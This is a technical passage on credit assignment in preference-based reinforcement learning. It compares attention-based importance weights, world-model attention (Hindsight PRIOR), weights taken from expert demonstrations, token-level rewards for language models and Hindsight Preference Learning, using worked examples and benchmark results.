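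A single correct set of weights doesn't always exist. Under SumSquare, another of Tang and colleagues' rules, each step adds $|r_t|\,r_t$ to the score. One can describe this as a reward of $r_t$ with a weight proportional to $|r_t|$, or as a reward of $|r_t|\,r_t$ with equal weights. Both descriptions are correct, so the rule determines how much each step adds but not which steps have more weight.

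### Attention as an explanation

Importance weights come from attention, and language-processing researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains what a network does. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), examined recurrent networks that classify text. The attention on a word often correlated only weakly with other measures of that word's importance. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that one shouldn't treat a plot of attention weights as the reason for a prediction.

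Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had changed the attention for one text at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged, whereas a real network has to produce its attention for all texts from the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which worked better on some datasets than on others. They also replaced attention with fixed equal weights. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original attention contributed little that needed explaining. More broadly, they argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention may offer one plausible explanation among several.

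For Preference Transformer, the case against is stronger in one respect, because the last-step and equal-weight models agree on all segments at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that an alternative works only for one input at a time therefore doesn't apply. Their other objection still does, since the existence of an alternative doesn't show that training would produce it. CoDeTr's plots suggest that training may find something reasonable.

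Their methods carry over directly. One could train Preference Transformer several times on the same labels from different random starting points and compare the weights, then fix all the weights at $1/H$ and check whether it predicts unseen choices less accurately. If the spikes in the weights move between runs, or if the predictions are just as good with equal weights, there is little reason to interpret the spikes as the labellers' priorities. Stable weights would be necessary but not sufficient for that reading, since a network's design could produce the same spikes in every run regardless of what people cared about.

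Even stable weights need careful reading. The vector behind each weight summarises all the steps so far, so a spike at step 60 may reflect a stumble at step 40. Multiplying each weight by its reward gives the amount that the step adds to the score, but this amount depends on the constant that the labels leave open. Consider the earlier segment with a short stride, a long stride and a stumble:

| | Short stride | Long stride | Stumble |
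|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Weight × reward | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| The same after adding 2 to every reward | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Weight × (reward − segment score) | −0.03 | 1.35 | −1.32 |

Adding 2 to every reward raises every segment's score by 2 and changes no prediction, but it reduces the stumble's contribution to zero. Subtracting the segment score from each reward before multiplying by the weight removes this dependence on the added constant. By that measure, the stumble matters almost as much as the long stride. The subtraction doesn't resolve the deeper ambiguity between different sets of weights, but the resulting quantity is better to plot than the weight or the reward alone.

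Attention has become a popular way to assign credit in other settings. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the attention of a language model's reward model to divide the final reward among the words of an answer. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) estimates each step's importance from the attention of a network that predicts future states. *AttnSR* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on long tasks, distributes credit among earlier steps according to how strongly later decisions attend to them. How well the whole attempt went determines whether the credit is positive or negative.

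In *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, Holmes and Chi (2025) train a transformer to predict an episode's return, then calculate each step's reward by setting the final attention on all the other steps to zero. The result is roughly attention multiplied by value, much like a weight multiplied by a reward in Preference Transformer. They consider it infeasible to recover the true step rewards from returns with current methods, and they don't require their rewards to add up to the return. They describe their method as "justified purely by the practical results". Good practical results are a sound reason to use the method for training a policy, but they wouldn't show that the attention had found the decisive steps.

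### Testing weights against marked moments

The cheapest useful test would replace human labellers with a scripted teacher. The teacher could score 100-step segments with a known rule, such as Tang and colleagues' Max rule, but reveal only which segment in each pair scored higher. Preference Transformer would then try to recover the rule's weights from about as many comparisons as Kim and colleagues collected, and its error could be measured over thousands of unseen segments. If it failed, the spikes in weights learned from human labels would be hard to trust. Success would show that the network can find unequal weights when they exist, although people may not follow any such rule.

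Testing the claim about people requires more information from the labellers than their choices. After choosing between two clips, they could mark the moments that decided their choice. The researchers would keep these marks out of training and check how often the marked moments have unusually high weights, or large values of weight × (reward − segment score), in several independently trained networks. Agreement between labellers on the same clips would indicate how well any model could match the marks.

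The comparison needs stronger baselines than chance, which is too easy to beat because labellers and networks both tend to pick out falls and turns. One baseline would pick the moments when the robot's movement changes fastest, and another would pick the moments when the sum model's rewards are most extreme. If the importance weights match the labellers' marks no better than these baselines do, they add nothing to explaining people's choices. Kim and colleagues support their claim with example plots and videos instead of marks of this kind.

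People don't always know why they chose something, so marks alone might mislead. One could also cut the short stretch around a highly weighted moment from both clips in the pair and ask new labellers to choose between the shortened clips. If the moment was decisive, their choices should differ from the original ones more often than after cutting a random stretch of the same length.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects something close to these marks. Because clip comparisons don't uniquely identify the reward of each step, labellers also pick reasons for their preference from a fixed list, and the reward model learns to predict both the preference and the reasons. But the reasons apply to the whole clip. A reason such as "It nearly hit an obstacle" narrows down what mattered, but it doesn't identify when that happened unless the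 clip contains only one near miss.

Response times and eye movements could supply information without people having to explain their choices. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but practically none about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with about the same increase in the odds of choosing it as one extra level of quality on the experiment's scale.

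For video clips, an eye tracker could also record what people watched at each moment and which parts they went back to. These records would help check the importance weights but would not replace marks. Xing notes that gaze may influence a choice but may also follow one that is already forming, and someone may stare at a fall because it is striking and still choose the robot that fell.

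## Weights taken from outside the preference labels

Comparisons of whole segments only partly determine how much credit each step should get, so two methods for robot tasks take that information from another source. Hindsight PRIOR, which Verma and Metcalf introduced in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, takes it from a network that predicts the agent's next state. Search-Based Preference Weighting, by Gao and colleagues, takes it from a recording of an expert doing the task. Both methods still learn a simple Markovian reward and need the outside source only while fitting it, so standard algorithms can train a policy on the learned reward.

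### Attention from a world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts how the environment will change. Verma and Metcalf train a transformer on the agent's own experience to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. They run it over a segment and record how much attention each step receives when the network predicts the state that follows. They average this attention over the network's layers to give each step $t$ a share $\alpha_t$, with the shares adding up to 1. They reason that the steps that best predict the future also summarise what happened, and that people attend to such steps when they judge behaviour.

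The reward model itself is an ordinary sum model with segment score $\hat G = \sum_t \hat r_t$. Hindsight PRIOR divides this score among the steps according to their shares and uses the results as targets for the step rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. The constant $\lambda$ is meant to put the two terms on the same scale, and its value was 1,000 for Meta-World and 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks. For a segment of three steps, the targets might be:

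| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attention share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Target | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3 |

The targets have the same total as the predicted rewards, so matching them exactly rearranges the credit without changing the segment score. A Markovian reward can't always match them. If the same step gets a high share in one segment and a low share in another, the network has to output a value in between.

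The formula has a weakness when a segment contains both good and bad steps, because every target has the same sign as the segment score. The robot that strides out and then stumbles has rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −1.7, which sum to a score of 1.0. If the world model gives the stumble 40% of the attention, the stumble's target is +0.4, so the extra loss pushes its reward up while training on the preference labels has to keep it down.

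The extra loss also favours a particular value for the constant added to every reward, which equal-length comparisons leave undetermined. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the table changes no predicted preference, but it makes the total and all the targets zero, so the extra loss disappears. Predicting the next state gives no reason to think this constant is the right one, and the choice of constant matters if episodes can end early.

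Hindsight PRIOR works online, collecting labels while the policy trains. It extends PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel. The agent acts randomly for 1,000 steps and is rewarded for exploring for the next 9,000. From then on, a scripted teacher labels a new batch of 50-step segment pairs at regular intervals, the reward model retrains on all the labels so far, and the policy continues training on the updated reward. The world model learns from the same stored experience as the policy, so it needs no extra interaction with the environment.

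### Gains and ablations

Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE and three of its extensions. SURF adds labels that the reward model generates, RUNE explores where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN uses the policy's performance to adjust the reward. The scores below are relative to an agent trained on the true reward. They are averages over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise them.

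| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (6 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control (3 tasks) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The paper reports that Hindsight PRIOR earned 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on DeepMind Control, which matches its lead over the average of the four methods it was compared with. Its lead over the best of them was about 18% on Meta-World and 7% on DeepMind Control. Hindsight PRIOR scored highest on all six Meta-World tasks, but on DeepMind Control, SURF scored higher on making the two-legged walker walk (0.66 against 0.60), and PEBBLE matched Hindsight PRIOR on the four-legged robot.

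Labels arrived on a fixed schedule, so a method that learned faster also used fewer labels. On a door-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps and PEBBLE after about 550,000. In the best case, Hindsight PRIOR needed half as many labels as the other methods to reach 80% success. On a window-opening task, it did better with a fifth of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

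None of the four rivals changes how credit is assigned, so the ablations say more about whether the attention shares matter. In one, every step got an equal share, which pulls each reward towards the segment's average. This did about as well as PEBBLE and sometimes slightly better. Most of the gain therefore depends on the shares being unequal. (It also suggests that flat rewards within a segment aren't always as harmful as Gao and colleagues suppose, since this loss flattens them further.)

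Another ablation trained the reward network to give similar internal representations to states with similar rewards and similar futures. This taught the network about the environment's dynamics without dividing credit among timesteps. The ablated version beat PEBBLE but not Hindsight PRIOR, so knowledge of the dynamics explains only part of the improvement. Exaggerating the differences in attention changed the results little, and Hindsight PRIOR worked about as well with segments of 200 steps as with 50.

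When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the labels hardly counted, the agent learned nothing. They conclude that knowing which states are important isn't enough. This is unsurprising, because the extra loss is zero when the reward is zero everywhere.

### Whether predictive steps are the ones people notice

The method assumes that states important to the world model are also important to the person labelling the segments. Verma and Metcalf list this as a limitation and add that different people may find different states important. They support the assumption only with examples. In the Atari platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the world model attended to the point from which the character jumped towards a rope, which a viewer could well consider the decisive moment.

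The match may not hold in general. In the robot tasks, the network receives the full state of the simulated robot, so the latest state and action should be enough to predict the next state, and a good world model could ignore everything earlier. Verma and Metcalf found that their model attends to earlier steps even when they aren't needed, so its attention is hard to interpret as a measure of how much each step matters for the prediction, let alone to a person.

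The world model also has no information about the task, so it would give a segment the same shares whether the labellers wanted a drawer open or shut. Some things that people care about also have no effect on what happens next. If a robot arm swings past someone's face with a centimetre to spare, the following states may be much the same as if it had kept its distance, but a labeller could reject the clip solely because of the near miss.

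The labels came from a scripted teacher, so the benchmark gains show only that the shares helped to recover the benchmark's rewards. The benefit could be larger or smaller with human labels.

Measuring where people look would be more direct. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people across 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. Gaze predicted the choice with 68% accuracy, and people looked longer at the image they chose and returned to it more often. These were still images, so the result doesn't show which moments of a clip matter.

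*Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) used the time that teachers spent looking at each object to help infer a reward from ambiguous demonstrations, and the resulting policies were better than those learned without gaze. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) suggests that gaze could similarly help to explain why someone gave a particular evaluation. The simplest way to use gaze in Hindsight PRIOR would be to replace $\alpha_t$ with a share based on the labellers' gaze.

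### Weights from an expert demonstration

Search-Based Preference Weighting uses a source that does know the task. For each step of a labelled segment, it finds the most similar state and action in an expert demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between the two. A softmax turns the distances into importance weights, and the segment score is a weighted sum of Markovian rewards:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

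The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. When $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the step that most resembles the expert's behaviour. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach equality and the model approaches the sum model, apart from the scale of the rewards.

Suppose a robot arm approaches the lid of a box, grips it and then drops it. The expert never dropped the lid, so the drop is the furthest from the demonstration:

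| | Approach | Grip | Drop | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest expert step | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | |
| Reward | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | |
| Weight with $\tau = 0.7$ | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Weight with $\tau = 2$ | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Preference Transformer learns weights and rewards from the same labels, so different combinations of the two can produce the same score. The methods in this section fix the weights before training the reward model. The labels then only have to determine the rewards, and a chance difference in weight can't grow during training. However, the labels also can't correct a wrong weight.

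The example shows how a weight can be wrong. If a person rejects the segment because of the drop, training lowers the rewards of its steps in proportion to their weights. With a temperature of 0.7, the grip's reward falls about seven times as fast as the drop's, although the grip was fine. Grips also appear in segments that people choose, where the same weights raise their reward quickly, so the error may cancel out over many labels. But the model will learn slowly about mistakes that the expert never made.

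Good behaviour that differs from the expert's has a similar problem. Suppose the expert opens a drawer by pulling the handle from the front, but the arm in one segment hooks it from below, which works just as well. A person prefers that segment, but most of the credit goes to the arm's ordinary approach to the drawer. The unfamiliar technique may end up with a lower reward than it deserves, even though it isn't penalised directly, and a policy trained on that reward would tend to avoid it. Demonstrations of several techniques would help. If every step in a segment is equally unlike the demonstration, the weights are equal and the method does no harm.

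### Results with one demonstration

Gao and colleagues tested their method offline on eight Meta-World tasks, using a single demonstration and 100 or 200 preference labels. Every reward model trained its policies with implicit Q-learning, and the figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs:

| | Sum model, 100 labels | Weighted, 100 labels | Sum model, 200 labels | Weighted, 200 labels |
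|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-unplug-side | 32.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 63.2 |
| Box-close | 1.6 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 74.8 |
| Sweep-into | 32.4 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Handle-pull-side | 30.0 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.0 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| Drawer-open | 92.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Lever-pull | 98.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 45.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 68.7 |

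The weighted model did better than the sum model in every comparison. Doubling the labels improved the weighted model but made the sum model slightly worse. Success rates often varied by 10 points or more between runs, so the small gap on dial-turn with 200 labels is little evidence of a real difference, but the gain on box-close is far too large to be noise. LiRE, a method that learns from ranked lists of segments and uses no demonstration, did better than the weighted model on handle-pull-side with either number of labels.

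The sum model was trained without the demonstration, so part of the gain could come from the extra information. Gao and colleagues therefore tried other ways of combining the demonstration with the preference labels. The best of these, which generates additional comparisons between expert and ordinary behaviour, averaged about 47% with 100 labels and 45% with 200. This is good evidence that weighting is a better way to use the demonstration than the alternatives.

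The demonstration alone wasn't enough. With a reward based only on closeness to the expert, the agent succeeded in 54% of attempts at sweep, more than it did with the weighted model and 100 labels. But it succeeded in under 2% of attempts at drawer-open and none at lever-pull.

With 200 labels, a temperature of 0.7 worked best among the values tried from 0.5 upwards, and equal weights did clearly worse than any of the unequal weights. This comparison supports the weighting more directly than the main results do, because it changes only the temperature. The best temperature will probably be different for other robots, since its effect depends on the number and units of the measurements used to compute the distance.

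Gao and colleagues also compared the distribution of the learned rewards with that of the true ones on peg-unplug-side. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger for more different ones, was 0.48 for the weighted model and 4.46 for the sum model. More than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05. The weighted model also gave most steps a low reward and a few a high one, whereas the sum model's rewards clustered between 0.4 and 0.5.

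This shows that the weighted model spreads its rewards more realistically, at least on one task. The divergence would still be 0.48 if the rewards were shuffled at random among the steps, so it doesn't measure whether the right steps get the high rewards. The average error per step would measure that.

In another test, experienced annotators supplied 200 labels for each of two tasks. The weighted model reached 56% on box-close and 70% on sweep-into, so its success doesn't depend on scripted labels. But the test left out the sum model, so it can't show how much the weights helped with human labels.

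### Weighting the score or adding a loss

The two methods differ in where the weights come from and in how they use them. To separate these, Gao and colleagues took their own weights and put them into Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss, with the distance-based weight $w_t$ in place of $\alpha_t$. With 200 labels, the success rates were:

| | Sum model | Weights in an extra loss | Weights in the score |
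|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| Handle-pull-side | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

They attribute the gap to a conflict between the two losses. The stumble with a positive target is one example. Putting the weights in the score avoids this conflict, because a step can then have both a large weight and a negative reward. The harm from the conflict should also depend on $\lambda$, which Verma and Metcalf set 200 times higher for one set of tasks than for the other.

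This comparison is about how the weights are used, so it doesn't show that expert demonstrations are a better source of weights than a world model. To test that, one would have to put the world model's attention into the segment score and run both versions on the same tasks.

### Token rewards in language models

Credit assignment in text poses the same problem. A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and people compare whole responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, learned a reward for each token and asked how to combine these rewards into a score. Their rewards are positive, so a plain sum favours long texts. They tried averages as well as a soft maximum, which lets the best tokens dominate:

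$$R = C\,\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{r_t/\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the average length of the texts being compared, and $\beta$ is a temperature. Raising a token's reward raises this score in proportion to $e^{r_t/\beta}$, so the rewards determine the importance weights. With the values used, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 2$, the best token counts at most 1.65 times as much as the worst.

When the model wrote five-token prompts for classifying text, the soft maximum was slightly better than the average on two of three datasets, but the differences were within the noise. For news summaries, the average was best and the soft maximum worst, by a small but consistent margin. Yang and colleagues explain that a few keywords can make a good prompt but not a good summary. Length may also matter, since the soft maximum sums exponentials and so still favours longer summaries. In the follow-up, *Segmenting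 Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give rewards to short phrases instead of tokens and average them, but they too say that the right way to combine rewards depends on the task and the dataset.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and use its attention to divide its score among the response's tokens. The shares add up to 1, so without discounting, every finished response keeps its total reward and the best response stays the same. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with attention shares, 6.44 with equal shares and 5.78 with the whole reward at the end, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward over the tokens rather than from using attention to set the shares. Attention made more difference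 on a task of writing positive film reviews (8.32 against 6.60 for equal shares).

As in Hindsight PRIOR, all the shares have the same sign, so a bad phrase in a good response still earns a positive reward. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Shapley values from game theory, which credit each phrase with the average change in score from adding it, across all possible orders of adding the phrases. Language models acting as judges preferred SCAR's summaries to the attention method's 60% of the time, and its answers to instructions 55% of the time. The calculation takes more computing power and relies on the reward model giving sensible scores to text with gaps in it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also estimates each token's contribution, using general tools for explaining a network's output, and then tunes how to turn the estimates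 into rewards.

*RED* (2024), an alternative that needs less computation, gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. A reward model that has learned only from complete responses may score unfinished ones inaccurately, even if it ranks complete responses well. The running totals of Early and colleagues' embedding-space LSTM carry the same risk.

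## Rewards that depend on what happens next

Labelled clips can contain far more lucky outcomes than an agent will meet in practice, and a reward model fitted to them may then assign high reward to the gamble itself instead of to the lucky outcome. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Search-Based Preference Weighting, try to prevent this in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) lets the reward for a step depend on the steps that follow it, then uses unlabelled recordings to estimate how often each kind of future occurs.

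### The gambling example

An agent chooses between two actions. The risky one leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. The safe one always leads to a neutral state with a reward of 0, and it has the higher expected return. The labelled data contain four pairs:

- In two pairs, the labeller prefers a lucky gamble to the safe action.
- In one pair, the labeller prefers a lucky gamble to an unlucky one.
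- In one pair, the labeller prefers the safe action to an unlucky gamble.

Every label is correct, but three of the five gambles in these pairs turn out well, when only one in ten should. Suppose all the rewards in a sum model start at 0. One update on the four pairs, with a learning rate of 1, gives these rewards:

| | Reward for the action | Reward in the resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky gamble | 0.5 | 1.5 |
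| Unlucky gamble | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Safe action | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The risky action gains because it beats the safe action twice and loses to it once. The pair of two gambles has no effect because both segments contain the same action.

The sum model doesn't have to make this mistake to fit the labels. A reward of 0 for both actions, a positive reward in the good state and a negative one in the bad state would fit all four pairs equally well, so what the model learns depends partly on chance. Gao and colleagues trained the sum model from 500 random starting points. It predicted every label correctly each time, but in almost half of the runs it gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one. HPL consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

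An agent trained on the sum model's rewards might still choose the safe action, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because policy training also takes the bad state's reward into account. The regret model would avoid the problem by treating the gamble as a mistake even when it pays off. But the labels here depend on outcomes, so a regret model would predict the wrong choice whenever a gamble that paid off is compared with the safe action.

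### Conditioning on the future, then averaging over it

HPL keeps the unweighted sum but makes each step's reward depend on the next $k$ steps of the segment, written $\sigma_{t:t+k}$:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t \mid \sigma_{t:t+k})$$

Near the end of a segment, the model uses whatever steps remain. The reward for the risky action can now depend on whether the good or the bad state follows, so a preference for a segment where the action led to the good state no longer raises the action's reward when it leads to the bad one.

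A future of several steps contains too many numbers to handle conveniently, so HPL compresses it with a *variational auto-encoder* (VAE), a model that learns to turn data into a short code and reconstruct them from it. The VAE has three networks:

- The *encoder* is a transformer whose mask allows each step to attend only to itself and later steps. It turns the future from step $t$ into a code $z_t$.
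- The *decoder* takes the current state and action together with the code, and reconstructs the states and actions of the next $k$ steps.
- The *prior* takes only the current state and action, and predicts which codes are likely to follow.

Gao and colleagues train all three on the unlabelled data by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim q}\big[\log p(\sigma_{t:t+k}\mid s_t,a_t,z_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid s_t,a_t,\sigma_{t:t+k})\,\|\,f(z_t\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

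Here $q$ is the encoder, $p$ the decoder and $f$ the prior. The first term improves the reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to those the prior predicts, which matters because the reward model trains on codes from the encoder but later scores codes from the prior. In practice, Gao and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.1.

They then fit the conditional reward $\hat r(s_t,a_t,z_t)$ to the preference labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. To produce a reward for policy training, they draw $N = 20$ codes from the prior for each state and action in the unlabelled dataset and average the results:

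$$\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a,z)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(s,a,z^{(i)})$$

Suppose the risky action has a conditional reward of +2 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad state follows. The average depends on which data supply the frequencies:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional reward | +2 | −1 | |
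| Frequency in the labelled pairs | 60% | 40% | +0.8 |
| Frequency in the environment | 10% | 90% | −0.7 |

With the true frequencies, the risky action gets $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.7$. The labels are therefore needed only to learn how good each outcome is, because the unlabelled data show how likely it is.

Twenty samples give a rough estimate. In this example, the average typically misses −0.7 by about 0.2, and about one estimate in eight includes no good outcome. These errors should largely cancel over many similar steps. An accident that follows an action 1% of the time would be missing from about four in five estimates, so the policy would receive a large penalty for it on a few steps.

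The averaged reward depends only on the current state and action, because these are the prior's only inputs. Gao and colleagues calculate it once for every step of the dataset, and any offline algorithm can then train on it without access to the future. The agent also doesn't need the extra memory that the LSTM reward models require. However, HPL has no record of the past, so it can't make the reward for treasure depend on a key that the agent picked up earlier.

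In the main experiments, $k$ is 5, which covers roughly 0.15 seconds for the walking and hopping robots. Gao and colleagues motivate HPL by arguing that people judge the overall outcome of a segment. But if a robot misplaces a foot and falls half a second later, the fall comes too late to affect the misstep's conditional reward.

### Results on matched data

Gao and colleagues tested HPL on Hopper and Walker2d, on four Meta-World tasks, and on Adroit, in which a simulated human-like hand has to rotate a pen or hammer a nail. Labels for the robots and the hand came from the human-labelled datasets released with Preference Transformer, with 100 or 500 comparisons for each locomotion dataset. The Meta-World tasks used 500 comparisons from a scripted teacher. All the reward models trained their policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), over five runs per task. The figures below average the reported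 scores, and "imitation" means copying the preferred segments:

| | Imitation | Sum model | Preference Transformer | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d, 4 datasets (normalised score) | 9.2 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
| Adroit, 4 datasets (normalised score) | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 27.2 |
| Meta-World, 4 tasks (success, %) | 29.5 | 55.5 | 32.0 | 61.3 |

HPL has the highest average in each group, but one dataset accounts for most of its lead on Adroit. On that dataset, which contains recordings of people rotating the pen, HPL scored 70.9 against 14.1 for the sum model, with a standard deviation of 23 between runs. The sum model scored higher than HPL on one Walker2d dataset, 69.5 to 64.1.

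HPL's small lead on Meta-World may come from dividing credit more usefully among the steps. It can't come from describing human judgement better, because the labels there were scripted.

Implementation details also affect scores greatly. On one Hopper dataset, the sum model scored 11.6 in the original Preference Transformer experiments and 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' version, a larger gap than the 19 points between their sum model and HPL. They prevented negative rewards on Hopper and Walker2d for every reward model, because policies otherwise did much worse on some of these tasks. They suspect that negative rewards encourage the robot to end the episode by falling. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to every reward, so this restriction helps to set it.

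Two further tests make the results more convincing. Because IQL might hide flaws in a reward, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiments with AWAC, an offline algorithm whose value estimates depend more directly on the policy being trained. HPL again had the highest average in all three groups, although its score on the human pen data fell to 44.7, not far above imitation's 35.4. Gao and colleagues also checked whether HPL benefits merely from averaging many predictions, but averaging 5 or 20 sum models trained from different starting points did not match HPL.

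There is little independent evidence about HPL. Gao, Shi and colleagues compared Search-Based Preference Weighting with five other offline methods in 2025, but they did not include HPL.

### Mismatched data and ablations

The gambling example suggests that HPL should help most when the labelled segments differ from the data on which the policy trains. Gao and colleagues tested this by combining labels from one dataset with unlabelled trajectories from another, in three combinations each for Hopper and Walker2d. The "medium" dataset comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything that policy experienced while learning, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert behaviour equally. In one combination, people had compared segments from medium-expert data, but the policy learned from medium data.

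HPL did better than the sum model and Preference Transformer in most of the six combinations, and its policies learned faster and more steadily. Better estimates of the future could explain this, but HPL also led on matched data, so the result doesn't establish that the prior is responsible. A more direct test would be to train the prior on the labelled segments instead and leave everything else unchanged. If the prior matters as much as the gambling example suggests, HPL should then lose much of its lead on mismatched data.

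Varying $k$ on the Meta-World tasks tests whether the future matters, because HPL reduces to the sum model at $k=0$. Success generally rose as $k$ increased, then fluctuated or fell once $k$ became too large. Gao and colleagues think this is because the VAE represents long futures poorly. A longer future also lets more steps share credit for the same event, which makes it harder to infer from the labels how much credit each step should get. If $k$ is as long as the segment, the first step's reward could account for the entire score.

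Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. HPL outperformed the sum model on the button-pressing task with either 1,000 or 10,000 unlabelled segments, and on nearly all the tasks and dataset sizes they tried. It also did better as they varied the number of labelled comparisons up to 1,000. The policy also trains on the unlabelled segments, so removing them affects more than the prior. The experiments therefore show that HPL doesn't need an enormous dataset, but not how much its estimate of the future improves with more data.

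### What happens when the policy improves

In the gambling example, chance alone decides what follows the risky action, so the 10% holds for every policy. In most robot tasks, what follows also depends on the agent's later actions. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), from which Gao and colleagues took the example, draws this distinction. It is about policies that learn to imitate the actions that preceded a high return. Imitating those actions can be misleading when the return came from luck, so the method removes information about the environment's randomness from the code that describes the future. HPL keeps that information in the code and averages over it afterwards, but this also averages over whatever the dataset's policy did next, including its mistakes.

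Suppose a robot arm can leave a can alone, for a segment score of 0, or reach for it. Reaching and gripping scores 2, while reaching and missing scores −1. The policy that produced the dataset grips the can in only 10% of its attempts. Here are three ways to divide the credit between the reach and the grip or miss that follows, all consistent with these scores and ignoring discounting:

| Share of the score given to the reach | Averaged reward for reaching | Reward for gripping | Total for an arm that always grips |
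|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | −0.35 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Three quarters | −0.525 | 0.5 | −0.025 |

An arm that has learned to grip every time should earn 2. With three quarters of the credit on the reach, it earns slightly less than 0, because the reward for reaching still reflects the old policy's 90% failure rate. Leaving the can alone therefore looks better than reaching for it.

HPL splits the credit for an outcome between steps rather than counting it twice, as long as the prior is accurate and the policy behaves as it did in the dataset. In the same example, all three divisions give the correct expected total of −0.7 for the dataset's own policy. Training makes the conditional rewards in a segment add up to its score, and averaging them over the right futures preserves the expected sum. Discounting adds a small distortion, since with $\gamma = 0.99$, moving credit five steps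 earlier makes it count about 5% more.

A reward can include credit for expected future outcomes without becoming outdated in this way. Knox and colleagues show that the optimal advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential. Later rewards therefore offset the early credit, whichever policy the agent follows. HPL's early and late rewards balance only if the agent's future resembles those in the dataset.

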